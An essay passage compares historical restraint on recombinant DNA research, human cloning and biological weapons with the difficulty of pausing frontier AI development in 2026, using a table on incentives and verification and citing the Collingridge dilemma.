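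Restraint over human cloning has lasted much longer. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned cloning people. Nobody is known to have done it, even in the United States, which has no national ban. But few people want a cloned child, and Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

Biological weapons are a less encouraging example. The United States gave them up unilaterally in 1969. A treaty banning them came into force in 1975, and most countries eventually joined it. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme until the country dissolved.

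| Technology | Prize for breaking ranks | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Some DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Scientific credit; products were years away | Biologists wanted to publish, and most needed public grants |
| Human cloning, since 1997 | Small, with a high risk of failure | A DNA test could confirm any public claim |
| Biological weapons, since 1975 | A possible military advantage | No inspections, and laboratories are easy to hide |
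| Frontier AI, in 2026 | Very large, and paid from the first good model | Large data centres are visible, but not what they are doing |

On both counts, AI in 2026 is harder to stop than the DNA experiments or cloning were. Its builders earn money from every improvement, long before AGI, and they no longer publish how they make their best models. The early income also weakens Grace's argument about the prize. A lab may agree that AGI could kill its owners and still profit from the next model, which probably won't kill them.

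In about 2018, when OpenAI wrote its Charter, AI looked more like the biology of 1974. A few hundred people did the most advanced work, they published most of it, and hardly anyone was earning money from language models. Stopping would have been easy, but the models could barely write a coherent page, and few people saw any reason to stop. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980: people can easily change the course of a young technology but cannot foresee its harms, and by the time they can, changing course has become hard. Berg and his colleagues avoided the dilemma because they stopped on suspicion, before anyone had shown that any of the experiments were dangerous.
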